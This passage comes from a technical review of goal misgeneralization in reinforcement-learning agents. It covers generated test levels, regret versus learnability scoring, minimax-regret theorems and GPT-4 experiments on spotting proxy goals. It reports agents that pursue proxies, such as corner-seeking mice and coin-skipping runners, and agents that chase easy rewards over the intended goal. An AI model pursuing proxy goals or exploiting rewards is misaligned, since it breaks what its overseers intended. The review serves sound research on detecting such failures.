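| Model sees neither a parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

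Most of the gain disappeared when the language model could no longer change the environment, and all of it disappeared when the model worked without feedback. But these results concern how useful the levels are for training, and a level that teaches an agent nothing can still reveal the agent's goal.

The interface in the appendix of Mitsides and colleagues' paper gives the model limited control over the game, although they describe the generated code as redefining the rules of interaction. The model can set twelve numbers, including how often monsters appear, how much damage they do and how fast the agent gets hungry. It can also place blocks, creatures and items, choose the starting floor and inventory, and select the achievements that make up the goal. It can't change the underlying game logic, and the prompt gives flying zombies as an example of something it can't create.

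With a similar interface for the known examples, a model could move the coin or the cheese, add surplus keys and leave only a few trees. It could also break the correlation in Monster Gridworld without lengthening the episode, by starting the agent in a world with no monsters and setting their spawn rate to zero. It could not add new colours or change a partner's route. The most it could do to control another creature's behaviour would be to set the distance at which monsters start to chase the agent.

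The instructions also steer the model away from the variation a tester wants, because they discourage "sideways" robustness unless it clearly helps the agent progress through the game. An agent that starts on a deep floor is supposed to have the equipment of one that played competently to get there. This is sensible for training, but it correlates depth with good equipment in the generated levels. All four starting levels also have three cows within four to eight tiles of the agent. Training in the ordinary game presumably weakens such regularities, but a generator can clearly add misleading correlations of its own.

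If the agent does well in a generated level but poorly at the same thing in ordinary Craftax, the prompt allows the language model to keep the goal and change the layout or difficulty. This comes closer to a test than the prompt's other options.

### When agents ignore the level's goal

A generated level gives Craftax's usual rewards plus a bonus for completing the level's own goal. Mitsides and colleagues explain that without the bonus, the agent collected easy rewards, such as those for gathering resources or eating, and did not pursue the goal the language model had designed. The levels were then no more useful than the ordinary game. The success rates also became misleading, because a level whose goal the agent ignored looked the same as one that was too hard.

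Their solution was to make the goal worth more than everything else. In training cycle t the bonus is

B_t = max(d, 2 × R_{t−1}),

where R_{t−1} is the agent's expected return in ordinary Craftax in the previous cycle and d is a fixed minimum. An agent that earns 40 in the ordinary game thus gets at least 80 for completing the goal. None of the versions in the table above leaves out the bonus, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

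The language model's description of the level included an objective that the reward did not favour. The agent was rewarded for collecting food and wood and pursued them, so this was not goal misgeneralization. A similar mismatch in a test would be easy to mistake for a wrong goal in the agent.

The bonus fixes the problem for training, but it also changes what the agent ought to do, and a variation used to test goals has to keep the intended goal the same. A level that gives a reward of 80 for killing a gnome, and ends the episode as soon as the agent has done so, has a different goal. A tester could still use the generated map and starting state, but would have to restore the original reward and the original rule for ending an episode.

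### The same game without a language model

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of agent in Craftax on levels built by ordinary program rules. The rules go through the game's achievements to produce tasks, start the agent with progress it made earlier in training, and adjust the difficulty to its success rate. The average return was 46.70 across three runs and 46.08 across three more, compared with 41.91 for ordinary training.

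These results lie between those of Dreaming in Code with the 80-billion-parameter model and with the largest one. The two studies used slightly different evaluations, so a one-point difference means little. But the rule-based system gained 4.8 points over its own baseline, and Dreaming in Code gained 7.0 over its own, so much of the benefit in this game evidently doesn't require a language model.

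Zhu and colleagues used their knowledge of the game to build its recipes, floors and dependencies into the rules, and they note that this replaces the knowledge a language model would otherwise supply. Similar rules could also generate tests, and they would need less compute and be easier to inspect than a language model's code. But they would only vary the features that the people who wrote them had thought to list, and a language model might help with this limitation.

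Their results also show that agents with similar returns can behave differently. In the second set of runs, the three agents had returns of 45.40, 47.50 and 45.33, but defeated a gnome warrior in 0%, 24.6% and 1.8% of episodes.

### Writing the whole game

In *OCTAX*, Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) had a language model write complete games for CHIP-8, a 1970s virtual machine with 35 instructions, 4 kilobytes of memory and a black-and-white display of 64 by 32 pixels. CHIP-8 programs are short, and the researchers' software can run thousands of games at once on a graphics card.

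The model receives tutorials, documentation, example programs and a description of the desired game. It writes the game in CHIP-8's assembly language, and a compiler checks the code. If compilation fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again until the program compiles. The pipeline then generates two Python functions that read the machine's registers (small storage cells) to find the score and whether the game has ended. To produce the next game, the pipeline adds a new difficulty to the description and gives it to the model with the previous code.

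Radji and colleagues tried this on one game, Target Shooter, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the generator. The player moves a crosshair to hit targets that appear at random places, and the game ends after a fixed number of them. In the second version the targets have a time limit, and in the third they also move. PPO agents reached returns of 10, 9 and 8 in the three versions. The researchers regard this as a meaningful difficulty gradient, which seems fair, though it is unclear whether even a perfect player could hit every target in the hardest version.

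A model that controls the whole program could make nearly every change in the table of known examples. Only the yellow line would need a substitute, such as a pattern, because the screen has no colours. However, the pipeline makes each game harder than the last rather than searching for such changes.

The reward is also easier to get wrong here. In a separate experiment, Radji and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the code of their 21 existing CHIP-8 games and asked it to work out the score and termination functions. It matched the researchers' versions for 57% of the score functions but only 19% of the termination functions, often because it missed conditions involving several registers. The model was small and could not run or debug anything, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the definitions that didn't match might still have been valid. Current models would probably do much better.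 But a compiler can't detect these mistakes, because a function that reads the wrong register still compiles.

### Environments for agents that are language models

Much recent work generates environments for language-model agents, which act through text or software tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites at least 300 works. *EnvACE* (2026) distinguishes systems that generate executable tools, databases, tasks and evaluators from systems in which a language model simulates the environment's responses.

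*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. A language model turns a theme into a detailed description and a structured specification, and coding agents then write the program in three layers. The lowest layer contains the rules and the reward, the next determines what the agent can observe, and the top one, called the skin, presents those observations as text or images. This division would be useful for testing goals because a tester could replace the skin, for example to recolour an object, without changing the code for the rules and the reward.

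Zhang and colleagues started from 100 themes and kept 36 environments with 358 levels, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. In eight of these environments, names have the opposite of their usual meaning, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Such an environment can distinguish an agent that acts on the word "poison" from one that acts on what the substance does. But the researchers measured competence, and reported that seven language models obtained between 12% and 49% of the achievable reward across all 36 environments.

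Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, used a language-model agent to simulate the environment in which another agent is trained or evaluated. The simulating agent consults a written record of how the real system works, tracks what has happened so far and responds to each of the other agent's actions. To test the simulation, the researchers replayed those actions in the real system. Across nine environments, the actions remained valid more often than those produced with simpler language-model simulators. This test requires a real system for comparison, so it cannot check a variation that exists only in the simulation, such as a moved coin.

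*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent based on Google's Gemini model that plays 3D games with keyboard and mouse commands. To let the agent improve without human demonstrations, the researchers had Gemini propose tasks that it could probably achieve from its current position. Gemini also scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, so in principle a detour for useless keys would lower the score. In ASKA, a game the agent had not trained on, practice on a fixed set of tasks raised its scores above 50 across the whole set.

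The same work also used Genie 3, a learned model that generates an interactive world as video. The agent had trained only in video games and research environments, but it could find its way to particular places in generated natural and urban worlds. *SIMA 2* thus tests an agent in held-out generated environments, but it again measures competence. The moved-coin test would also be difficult to run this way, because a learned world has no variable for the coin's position. The tester relies on the model to put the coin in the right place and on another model to recognize from the video whether the agent took it.

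### What to check before a level becomes a test

Before using a generated level to test what goal an agent has learned, a tester needs to know that the level's code runs, that an agent can solve it and that its reward still matches the intended goal. The systems above check some of these conditions much more thoroughly than others.

| System | Does it run? | Can an agent solve it? | Does the reward express the goal? |
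|---|---|---|---|
| EnvGen, Zala and colleagues | The simulator loads the settings | No separate check in the procedure | The model has no setting for the reward |
| Dreaming in Code, Mitsides and colleagues | Short trial run | No check before training | No check, and the bonus changes the reward |
| Octax, Radji and colleagues | Compiler, with repeated repairs | Only by training agents on the game | No automatic check of the generated functions |
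| AutoEnv, Zhang and colleagues | Trial run by a language-model agent | A generated program checks that the goal is reachable | The same program checks the reward structure, and two agents of different strength play the game |

A level can run without errors and still be impossible to complete. In Craftax, an agent can't craft a tool that is worse than the one it already has, so it can't complete a level that gives it an iron pickaxe and then requires it to make a stone one. Dreaming in Code tries to prevent such cases by instructing the language model to list the achievements that the starting equipment already covers. The trial run would not catch a mistake in that list. During training, the agent would have a success rate of zero, as it would in a level that was possible but too hard.

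A single success by any player, human or machine, proves that a level can be solved. In a maze, a simple path search can also prove this, and it finds the shortest route, which the tester needs to calculate the best possible return. Richer games have no equally simple method, and repeated failures don't prove that a level is unsolvable.

Checking the reward takes more thought. For CoinRun, a tester could write two simple players, one that takes the moved coin and one that runs past it to the end, and confirm that only the first gets the reward. Zhu and colleagues do a small check of this type in their rule-based curriculum. They require that the target achievement not already count as completed when the episode begins, so that the agent doesn't get credit for something the level gave it. AutoEnv's checking programs are more general, but the coding agents that write them also write the environment,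 so both could contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

Of AutoEnv's 100 environments, 65 passed all its checks. Strict checks can also exclude useful goals and levels, as Zhu and colleagues found when they examined a version of Dreaming in Code with a smaller language model and additional rules. One rule allowed an achievement as a goal only if the agent had reached at least 30% success on everything before it. The agents never reached 30% on entering the mines, so 27 of the 67 achievements could never become goals. Another rule rejected levels that started the agent on a floor it would normally have to work its way down to. Without this rule, all three runs passed the researchers' thresholds for skills on the deeper floors, which none had done before. A tester would have even more reason to want such levels, because correlations from training are likely to break in unusual starting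 states.

AutoEnv's last check could cause a similar problem, leading a tester who adopted it to discard levels that expose a wrong goal. The check rejects an environment if a weaker language model consistently earns more reward than a stronger one, on the grounds that the reward must then be close to random. But a distinguishing level can produce the same pattern. If two agents pursue the same proxy goal, the more capable one reaches it more reliably and may earn less on the intended goal, just as the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner scored far below a random policy.

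## Choosing environments by regret or learnability

A language model can write far more levels than an agent can usefully play, so a generating system needs a rule for choosing among them. Two common scores, regret and learnability, depend on how well the agent does in each level.

Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent obtains there. In the notation used earlier for the intended goal,

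G(π, θ) = max V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. An agent that runs past a moved coin has high regret because some other policy would have taken it. This is true whether or not anyone suspected that the agent was heading for the wall, which makes regret attractive for finding proxies that nobody has named.

### An adversary that picks the levels

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm decides which settings the agent trains on next. One of their examples is a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily specify that the objects may lie anywhere in the bin, but could hardly list every arrangement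 that is hard to pick from.

Domain randomization is the simplest approach, but random walls rarely form an interesting maze. An adversary can instead search for levels that minimize the agent's return, but it tends to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by doing this, because the best possible return in such a maze is 0 and so is the regret. Dennis and colleagues trace the three approaches to old rules for decisions under ignorance, by Laplace, Wald and Savage respectively.

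The difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible return in most games. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates it with a second agent:

1. The adversary, itself a learning program, sets the parameters of a level.
2. The agent that the researchers want to train, called the protagonist, plays the level several times, and so does a second agent, the antagonist.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
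4. Training pushes the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it.

The adversary therefore does best with levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist improves, the levels have to become harder. The researchers used PAIRED to train agents to perform well in unfamiliar environments and did not test what goals the agents had learned.

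PAIRED could easily miss a wrong goal. Both agents learn from the same levels, so both may learn to run to the right. If neither ever touches a moved coin, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible level. Accidental successes help because PAIRED counts only the antagonist's best attempt. If the antagonist bumps into the coin in 30% of its attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success about 97% of the time.

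### Two theorems about rare levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about training against a regret-maximizing adversary.

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. It never finds the exact optimum, so Theorem 1 covers every policy whose average return is within a small δ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. As before, a fraction α of the training levels and a fraction β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In a C-distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy can lower the return on the intended goal by more than C. If α ≤ δ, some policy within δ of the best in training is also best for the proxy in deployment, where it falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

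A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere gets the full return in non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average in training. Suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, every deployment level is distinguishing, and C is 0.5. The policy then loses at most 0.001 on average in training but more than 0.5 in deployment. Theorem 1 implies only that the training objective barely penalizes this policy, not that training will find it.

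Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. A minimax-regret policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret across levels. According to the theorem, any policy within δ of this ideal is also within δ of the best possible return in deployment, as long as the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose.

If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within δ of that has a regret of at most δ in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels it meets later. This proof doesn't depend on the proxy or on α. The policy might still pursue a proxy, for example by picking up a useless key, but only if this lowers its return by at most δ.

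Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within δ of the best return for every possible mix of levels must be within δ of minimax regret. Their guarantee also holds, with a looser bound, when the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary always finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the policy is within δ + η of the best return.

### Levels that look the same

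CoinRun violates one assumption of Theorem 2 because its agent sees only the part of the level around its character. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how much trouble this can cause with an example in which two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. Choosing the correct end earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. The safest policy is to pick an end at random, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze. The other levels are ordinary mazes where reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret there can't exceed 0.9.

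An adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, so the agent may never become good at the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A minimax-regret policy could ignore the goal in every ordinary maze, with a regret of 0.9. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to agents with a limited view, they have to add the difference in unavoidable regret to the permitted loss. That difference is 1 in this example, so the theorem places no limit on the agent's loss in ordinary mazes.

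Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement that begins once the agent has minimized its worst regret. It holds the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the worst levels, then minimizes the worst regret over the remaining levels, and repeats this until it has covered all levels. This preserves the guarantee on the worst levels, and the bound on the rest can only improve. In experiments that again tested competence, their ReMiDi algorithm kept improving where ordinary regret-based training stagnated. They acknowledge that covering every level is infeasible in practice.

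### Regret-based training in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory on agents trained in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese in the corner, a maze with cheese on a dish, and Keys and Chests. They observed which goals the agents pursued, so their results are direct evidence about goal misgeneralization. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also ran training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They trained the agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and then measured average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

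The researchers compared three ways of choosing training levels. Domain randomization draws levels from the fixed mix. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, estimates the agent's regret in newly drawn levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, and stores the edited levels if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the researchers allowed only edits that preserve a level's class, such as adding a wall.

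PLR⊥ and ACCEL both require a value for the best possible return in each level. One version of each method used the highest return the agent had obtained in the level, and the other used an "oracle", a program that calculates the true maximum. The oracle runs a shortest-path search for the cheese mazes and compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects for Keys and Chests.

With domain randomization, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but had not tried smaller shares. The regret-based methods needed much smaller shares. All of them worked at 1% in the corner maze, and ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three environments at every nonzero share the researchers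 tried.

The failing agents still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in the distinguishing ones, so they had not lost their skill. Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In the dish maze, longer training eventually solved the problem when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. When distinguishing levels were rarer, domain randomization achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

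Regret-based training also failed in several cases. ACCEL couldn't find distinguishing levels when the original mix contained none and its edits couldn't create any. When edits could put the cheese anywhere, it filled its store with distinguishing levels from the same mix. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the simpler estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels there, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by luck. The estimate relied on the agent's best past return, so it understated how useful those levels were.

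The researchers also took one trained agent per method, put it in a single maze and tried the cheese in 122 positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed at particular ones. An average over random levels would largely hide these failures.

The researchers also tried selecting levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In most of the corner-maze runs, about 80% of the stored levels then had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, as one would expect from Dennis and colleagues' argument for regret.

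### Why many systems use learnability instead

The oracle needs a program written for each game, so most methods rely on rough estimates of regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates in a robot navigation game. One compares the agent's best past return in a level with the returns it predicted, and the other uses the errors in those predictions. Across 2,500 levels, the first estimate tended to rise slightly with the agent's success rate, although true regret falls as the agent succeeds more often. The second was so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often scored as highly as useful ones. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

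Rutherford and colleagues chose levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much the agent could still improve. The score is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores and mixes them with new random ones.

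Agents trained this way did better than those trained with PLR or ACCEL in four sets of environments, mainly on the levels where each agent was weakest. The gap was not due to true regret, because when Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is then close to regret, the results matched those of learnability. The same score did poorly when impossible levels were included, because it ranked them highest. All of these experiments measured competence, in tasks that could end only in success or failure.

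Researchers have since used learnability in systems with language models. Mitsides and colleagues cite these findings as their reason for using it in *Dreaming in Code*, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses it to select questions for training language models to reason. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes regret and learnability as serving the same purpose in constructing environments. Treating them as equivalent is reasonable if the purpose is to keep training neither too easy nor too hard, but wrong if it is to find misgeneralized goals.

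### The moved coin under each score

Suppose taking the coin gives a reward of 1, rewards are not discounted, and the best possible return in every solvable level is 1. The agent's average return then equals its success rate p, and its regret is 1 − p. The last column of the table uses the agent's best return so far instead of the best possible return.

| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability | Regret estimated from best past return |
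|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved coin that the agent never touches | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved coin that the agent hits by accident | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Difficult course with the coin at the end | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Moved coin that no one can reach | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only true regret puts the second row first. That level is the most revealing of the five, because the agent ignores a coin that it could have taken. Learnability gives it the same score as the level with an unreachable coin and prefers the difficult course, which shows nothing about the agent's goal. A system that keeps levels with high learnability would therefore discard the best test. (Regret has its own ambiguity, since a reachable coin that the agent is too clumsy to get also scores 1.)

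Discarding that level makes sense for training, because an agent that never touches the coin never receives the reward and has nothing to learn from. The level with accidental hits would still have a high learnability of 0.21, and training on many levels like it might well teach the agent to go for the coin. Selecting by learnability could therefore also reduce goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this possibility but note that nobody had studied it.

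The last column shows that an estimate of regret can have the same blind spot as learnability. A tester can avoid this without finding the best policy, because if any player, even a simple script, earns u in a level where the agent earns v, the agent's regret is at least u − v. In the second row, a script that walks to the moved coin and takes it is enough to establish a regret of 1.

### What a language model can and can't add

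Theorem 2 applies only to levels in the level space. In the original CoinRun, where the coin never moves, an agent that reliably runs to the right has almost no regret in any level, so its policy is nearly a minimax-regret policy. The theorem therefore doesn't help here until someone adds levels with moved coins.

A language model that writes code could widen the space in this way. The experiment with ACCEL's edits suggests how much this could matter, because the same algorithm failed when its edits couldn't move the cheese out of the corner and succeeded when they could. A person had programmed the edit that moved the cheese, but a language model might produce such an edit without anyone having listed the cheese's position as something to vary.

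A language model can't provide the adversary that the theorem assumes. Suppose the model writes twenty variations and a tester keeps the one with the highest regret. The worst level in the whole space could have higher regret by an unknown amount, which is the η in the weakened guarantee. If the model never proposes moving the coin, asking it for a thousand more variations won't shrink this gap. The proof therefore gives no assurance about an agent that passes such a test, though a single level with high regret can still expose a problem.

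Faulty rewards can also distort the choice of levels, because the guarantee assumes a correct reward in every level. Suppose a language model also writes the reward code and mistakenly gives a point each time the character touches a wall. The best possible return is then very high, and so is the regret of an agent that correctly goes for the coin. Choosing levels by regret would favour this faulty level over a genuine distinguishing level. If the code instead gave no reward for the moved coin, the best return would fall to 0 and a good test would look worthless.

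*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) comes close to combining model-written levels with regret. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. In each round, the model writes several new versions of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the current environment. The system then calculates the mixture of all policies so far that has the highest success rate in its worst environment. The model then writes several new versions of the environment, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

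This selects for low return rather than high regret, so the adversary could again be rewarded for impossible levels. The researchers screen out impossible mazes with handwritten checks and suggest regret as a future improvement. They measure success rates, so the study tests competence. The environments get harder mostly through larger grids, more obstacles and locked doors, and the researchers don't look for correlations that a policy might have learned to rely on.

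Language models could still help test goals by writing policies. For each variation, a tester could ask the model for a program that achieves the intended goal and compare its return with the agent's. If the program takes the coin and the agent doesn't, the difference in return is a lower bound on the agent's regret, provided the reward is right. If the program also fails, the tester learns little.

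## Whether a language model finds the misleading correlation

A regret score can identify a level with a moved coin only after someone has written it. To write that level unprompted, a language model has to detect that the coin never moves, or at least identify its position as possibly important. The closest direct test of this is early and used an old model. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo where a trained maze agent might fail.

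### A question about a mouse in a maze

The experiment used the Procgen maze in which Langosco and colleagues' mouse had learned to go to the top right corner. During training, the cheese appeared at random within a region in that corner, and the size of the region varied from 1 to 10. At size 1, the goal and the corner were indistinguishable. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere, so where the agent went was direct evidence of its goal.

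They paused training after 50 million steps and recorded 300 episodes for GPT-4 to analyze. The printed prompt shows each maze as a grid of numbers (1 for a wall, 0 for an open square, 2 for the mouse's starting square and 10 for the cheese), followed by the squares the mouse visited. They told GPT-4 that the mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese and that training seemed to work, then asked for settings in which the mouse would fail to get the cheese despite succeeding in training. They report that in 80% of their queries, GPT-4 clearly indicated that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

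The one answer they print is vaguer than that. It lists eight changes that might cause trouble:

- walls that move
- a different cheese location
- larger or more complex mazes
- a different maze structure
- irregular shapes
- different starting points
- a different reward
- distractors such as fake cheese

GPT-4 could have written the same list without using the episodes. It warns that the agent may learn to go to a fixed spot and then miss cheese elsewhere, but it doesn't mention the top right corner, although the recorded mazes would have shown where the cheese lay. It also writes "if the mouse always starts from the same point", when it could have checked this in the grids.

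Only moving the cheese reliably separates it from the corner. New walls and starting squares leave the cheese in the corner, and fake cheese elsewhere doesn't affect where a corner-seeking mouse goes. Changing the reward may also change the intended goal.

Nait El Barj and Sautory built only one of the eight suggested variations, the change of location. They already knew the proxy from Langosco and colleagues' work. A tester who didn't know it would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking the right variation at random. That tester could also build all eight and use the agent's behaviour to find which one mattered, so the method might still work without a person who knows the answer, but this study doesn't provide evidence that it does.

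The test also lacks a control. The researchers don't report asking GPT-4 about an agent trained with cheese all over the maze. If GPT-4 had suggested moving the cheese just as often for that agent, the 80% would reflect standard advice rather than a discovery about the agent they tested. The researchers also don't give the number of queries.

### From preferences to a new reward

The rest of the study is about repairing the agent. The simplest repair would have been to continue training in mazes with the cheese in other places. Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that this was impossible, either because the training environment couldn't be changed or because the true reward was unavailable in the new mazes. They used GPT-4's judgements to make a substitute reward:

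1. They let the agent play in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 episodes and cut each to at most 50 steps. The mouse reached the cheese within that limit in 46% of them.
2. They formed 1,800 pairs of episodes from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which episode in each pair it preferred. It chose the second one in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
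3. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences.
4. They resumed training in the original mazes, with the reward model either replacing the original reward or combined with it in equal parts.

The reward model assigns a number to each move. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of these numbers over two episodes, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

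exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

A difference of 2 between the sums corresponds to a probability of about 88%. On validation pairs, the network's clear preferences matched GPT-4's at least 95% of the time, but the network recovered only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

All the agents kept the maximum training reward. For cheese regions of sizes 2 to 7 and 9, the agent with the reward model alone did better in the test mazes than one trained throughout on the original reward. The gain was largest at size 4 and shrank for large regions, where the ordinary agent learned to find the cheese by itself.

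The method brought no improvement at size 1, the classic failure case. The reward model penalizes a mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, but in step 4 the cheese is always in the corner, so the penalty never applies. The mazes from step 1 would have been enough to test for wrong goals, because the agent's misses were already visible in them.

In those mazes, as in the final test mazes, the cheese can be anywhere. The agent's weights were never updated in them, but the reward model learned from them, so the final test doesn't use a fully held-out variation.

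Nait El Barj and Sautory found that GPT-4 was better at judging maze solutions than at producing them. When shown 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly judged whether they did 77% of the time. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, though none needed more than three moves. They see this as promising for supervising agents that are more capable than their supervisors. The evidence for that is weak, because guessing would score 50%, and a short program could judge every path correctly by checking whether it includes the cheese's square. Neither figure measures whether a model can notice a misleading correlation.

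### Recall of published failures

GPT-4 Turbo may simply have been trained on text about this maze. Langosco and colleagues' examples were public and discussed online well before the model's release in November 2023. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post online by November 2022, lists goals that the CoinRun agent could have learned, including going to the end of the level, picking up the coin and then going to the end, and, in a footnote, always travelling to the right. The post also gives five possible goals for Monster Gridworld and rules out two of them because they would already fail in training.

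The prompt about the mouse used the same animal, kind of maze and cheese as the published experiment, so GPT-4 Turbo may have recalled the answer. Recall is still useful, because an engineer who knows about CoinRun will also check whether the goal ever moves. But a success rate on a well-known failure is a poor estimate of the rate on a correlation that nobody has written about. A better test would change both the story and the correlation, for example to a robot looking for a battery that always lies beside the longest wall. Repeating the experiment with a current model would help less, since newer models were probably trained on more text about the maze than GPT-4 Turbo was.

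### Reading the environment and watching the agent

A language model can look for a proxy by reading the environment's description or code, or by watching what the agent does. Nait El Barj and Sautory gave GPT-4 both a description and recordings, so their result doesn't show which of the two GPT-4 used.

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, shows why the code can be more useful than recordings. As *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains, the game moves the opponent's paddle to the height of the ball, so the two positions are almost perfectly correlated. An agent that relies on the paddle can still reach the maximum score and make the right moves, and a recording of its training games looks faultless. Someone reading the code would see that the paddle follows the ball and could write a version in which it stands still. (This example has also been published, so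 it couldn't serve as a fair test either.)

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines ambiguity between goals in terms of the training environment and its objective, so someone reading the code could in principle find it before anyone trains an agent. The code doesn't reveal which feature a trained agent relies on, however, and even a small game may contain many such ambiguities. If 30 features never vary in training, there are 30 ways to change one of them and 435 ways to change two.

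Watching the agent can narrow the list of possible goals, but recordings from training help little, because the mouse behaves the same way there whether its goal is the cheese or the corner. The 300 maze episodes could show that the cheese was always near the corner, but a line of description would have conveyed this more briefly. To tell which goal the mouse learned, the model has to see it play in changed levels, and someone has to choose the changes.

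Watching the agent is therefore most useful in a loop, where the model sees what the agent did in one variation and then writes the next. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) offers some support from a different task, in which language models had to work out the hidden rules of black-box systems. Their two main faults were building needlessly complicated explanations and failing to use information they already had, much as GPT-4's printed answer did not account for the position of the cheese. Letting the models choose their own inputs reduced these faults, though how much depended on the complexity of the task.

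### Systems that inspect an agent before choosing its next environment

Several systems from 2026 use such a loop for training. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), teams of agents trained in StarCraft battles. After every ten million training steps, a model that accepts video received a recording of one episode, between one and ten seconds long, along with the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It then chose the next task from 12 maps and ten difficulty settings.

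In one recording, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. The win rate was 0%, but the model kept the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. After further training on each of three maps kept for testing, teams from this curriculum won 53%, 84% and 76% of their battles. Without the videos, teams from the same system won 51%, 0% and 21%.

A recording can therefore contain useful information that is missing from the score, and a test for wrong goals depends on such information. But Pantè and colleagues told their model to evaluate performance and pick an "interesting", reachable task. They didn't ask it what the agents were pursuing, and it could choose only maps and difficulties. The study measured competence and reports no wrong goals. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, so its limits are weak evidence of what current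 models could see in a video.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, look more systematically for the causes of failure in agents that search simulated houses for an object. Their system, WEDGE, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 successful and 15 failed episodes, each described by measurements from a fixed list, such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest path. The model proposes a feature that might explain the failures and writes a Python function to calculate it. WEDGE then calculates the feature for every recorded episode and compares the success rates in the lowest and highest thirds of its values. It keeps the feature only if the difference is large enough and the feature passes three other checks, including that it varies across the episodes.

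One agent's success rate differed by 37.3 percentage points depending on how much of the route had the object out of sight. Two rounds of training with new environments, which had long stretches where the object was out of sight, then raised the agent's overall success rate from 51.6% to 55.7%. The weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues report concern visibility and distance, so WEDGE found limits of ability rather than wrong goals.

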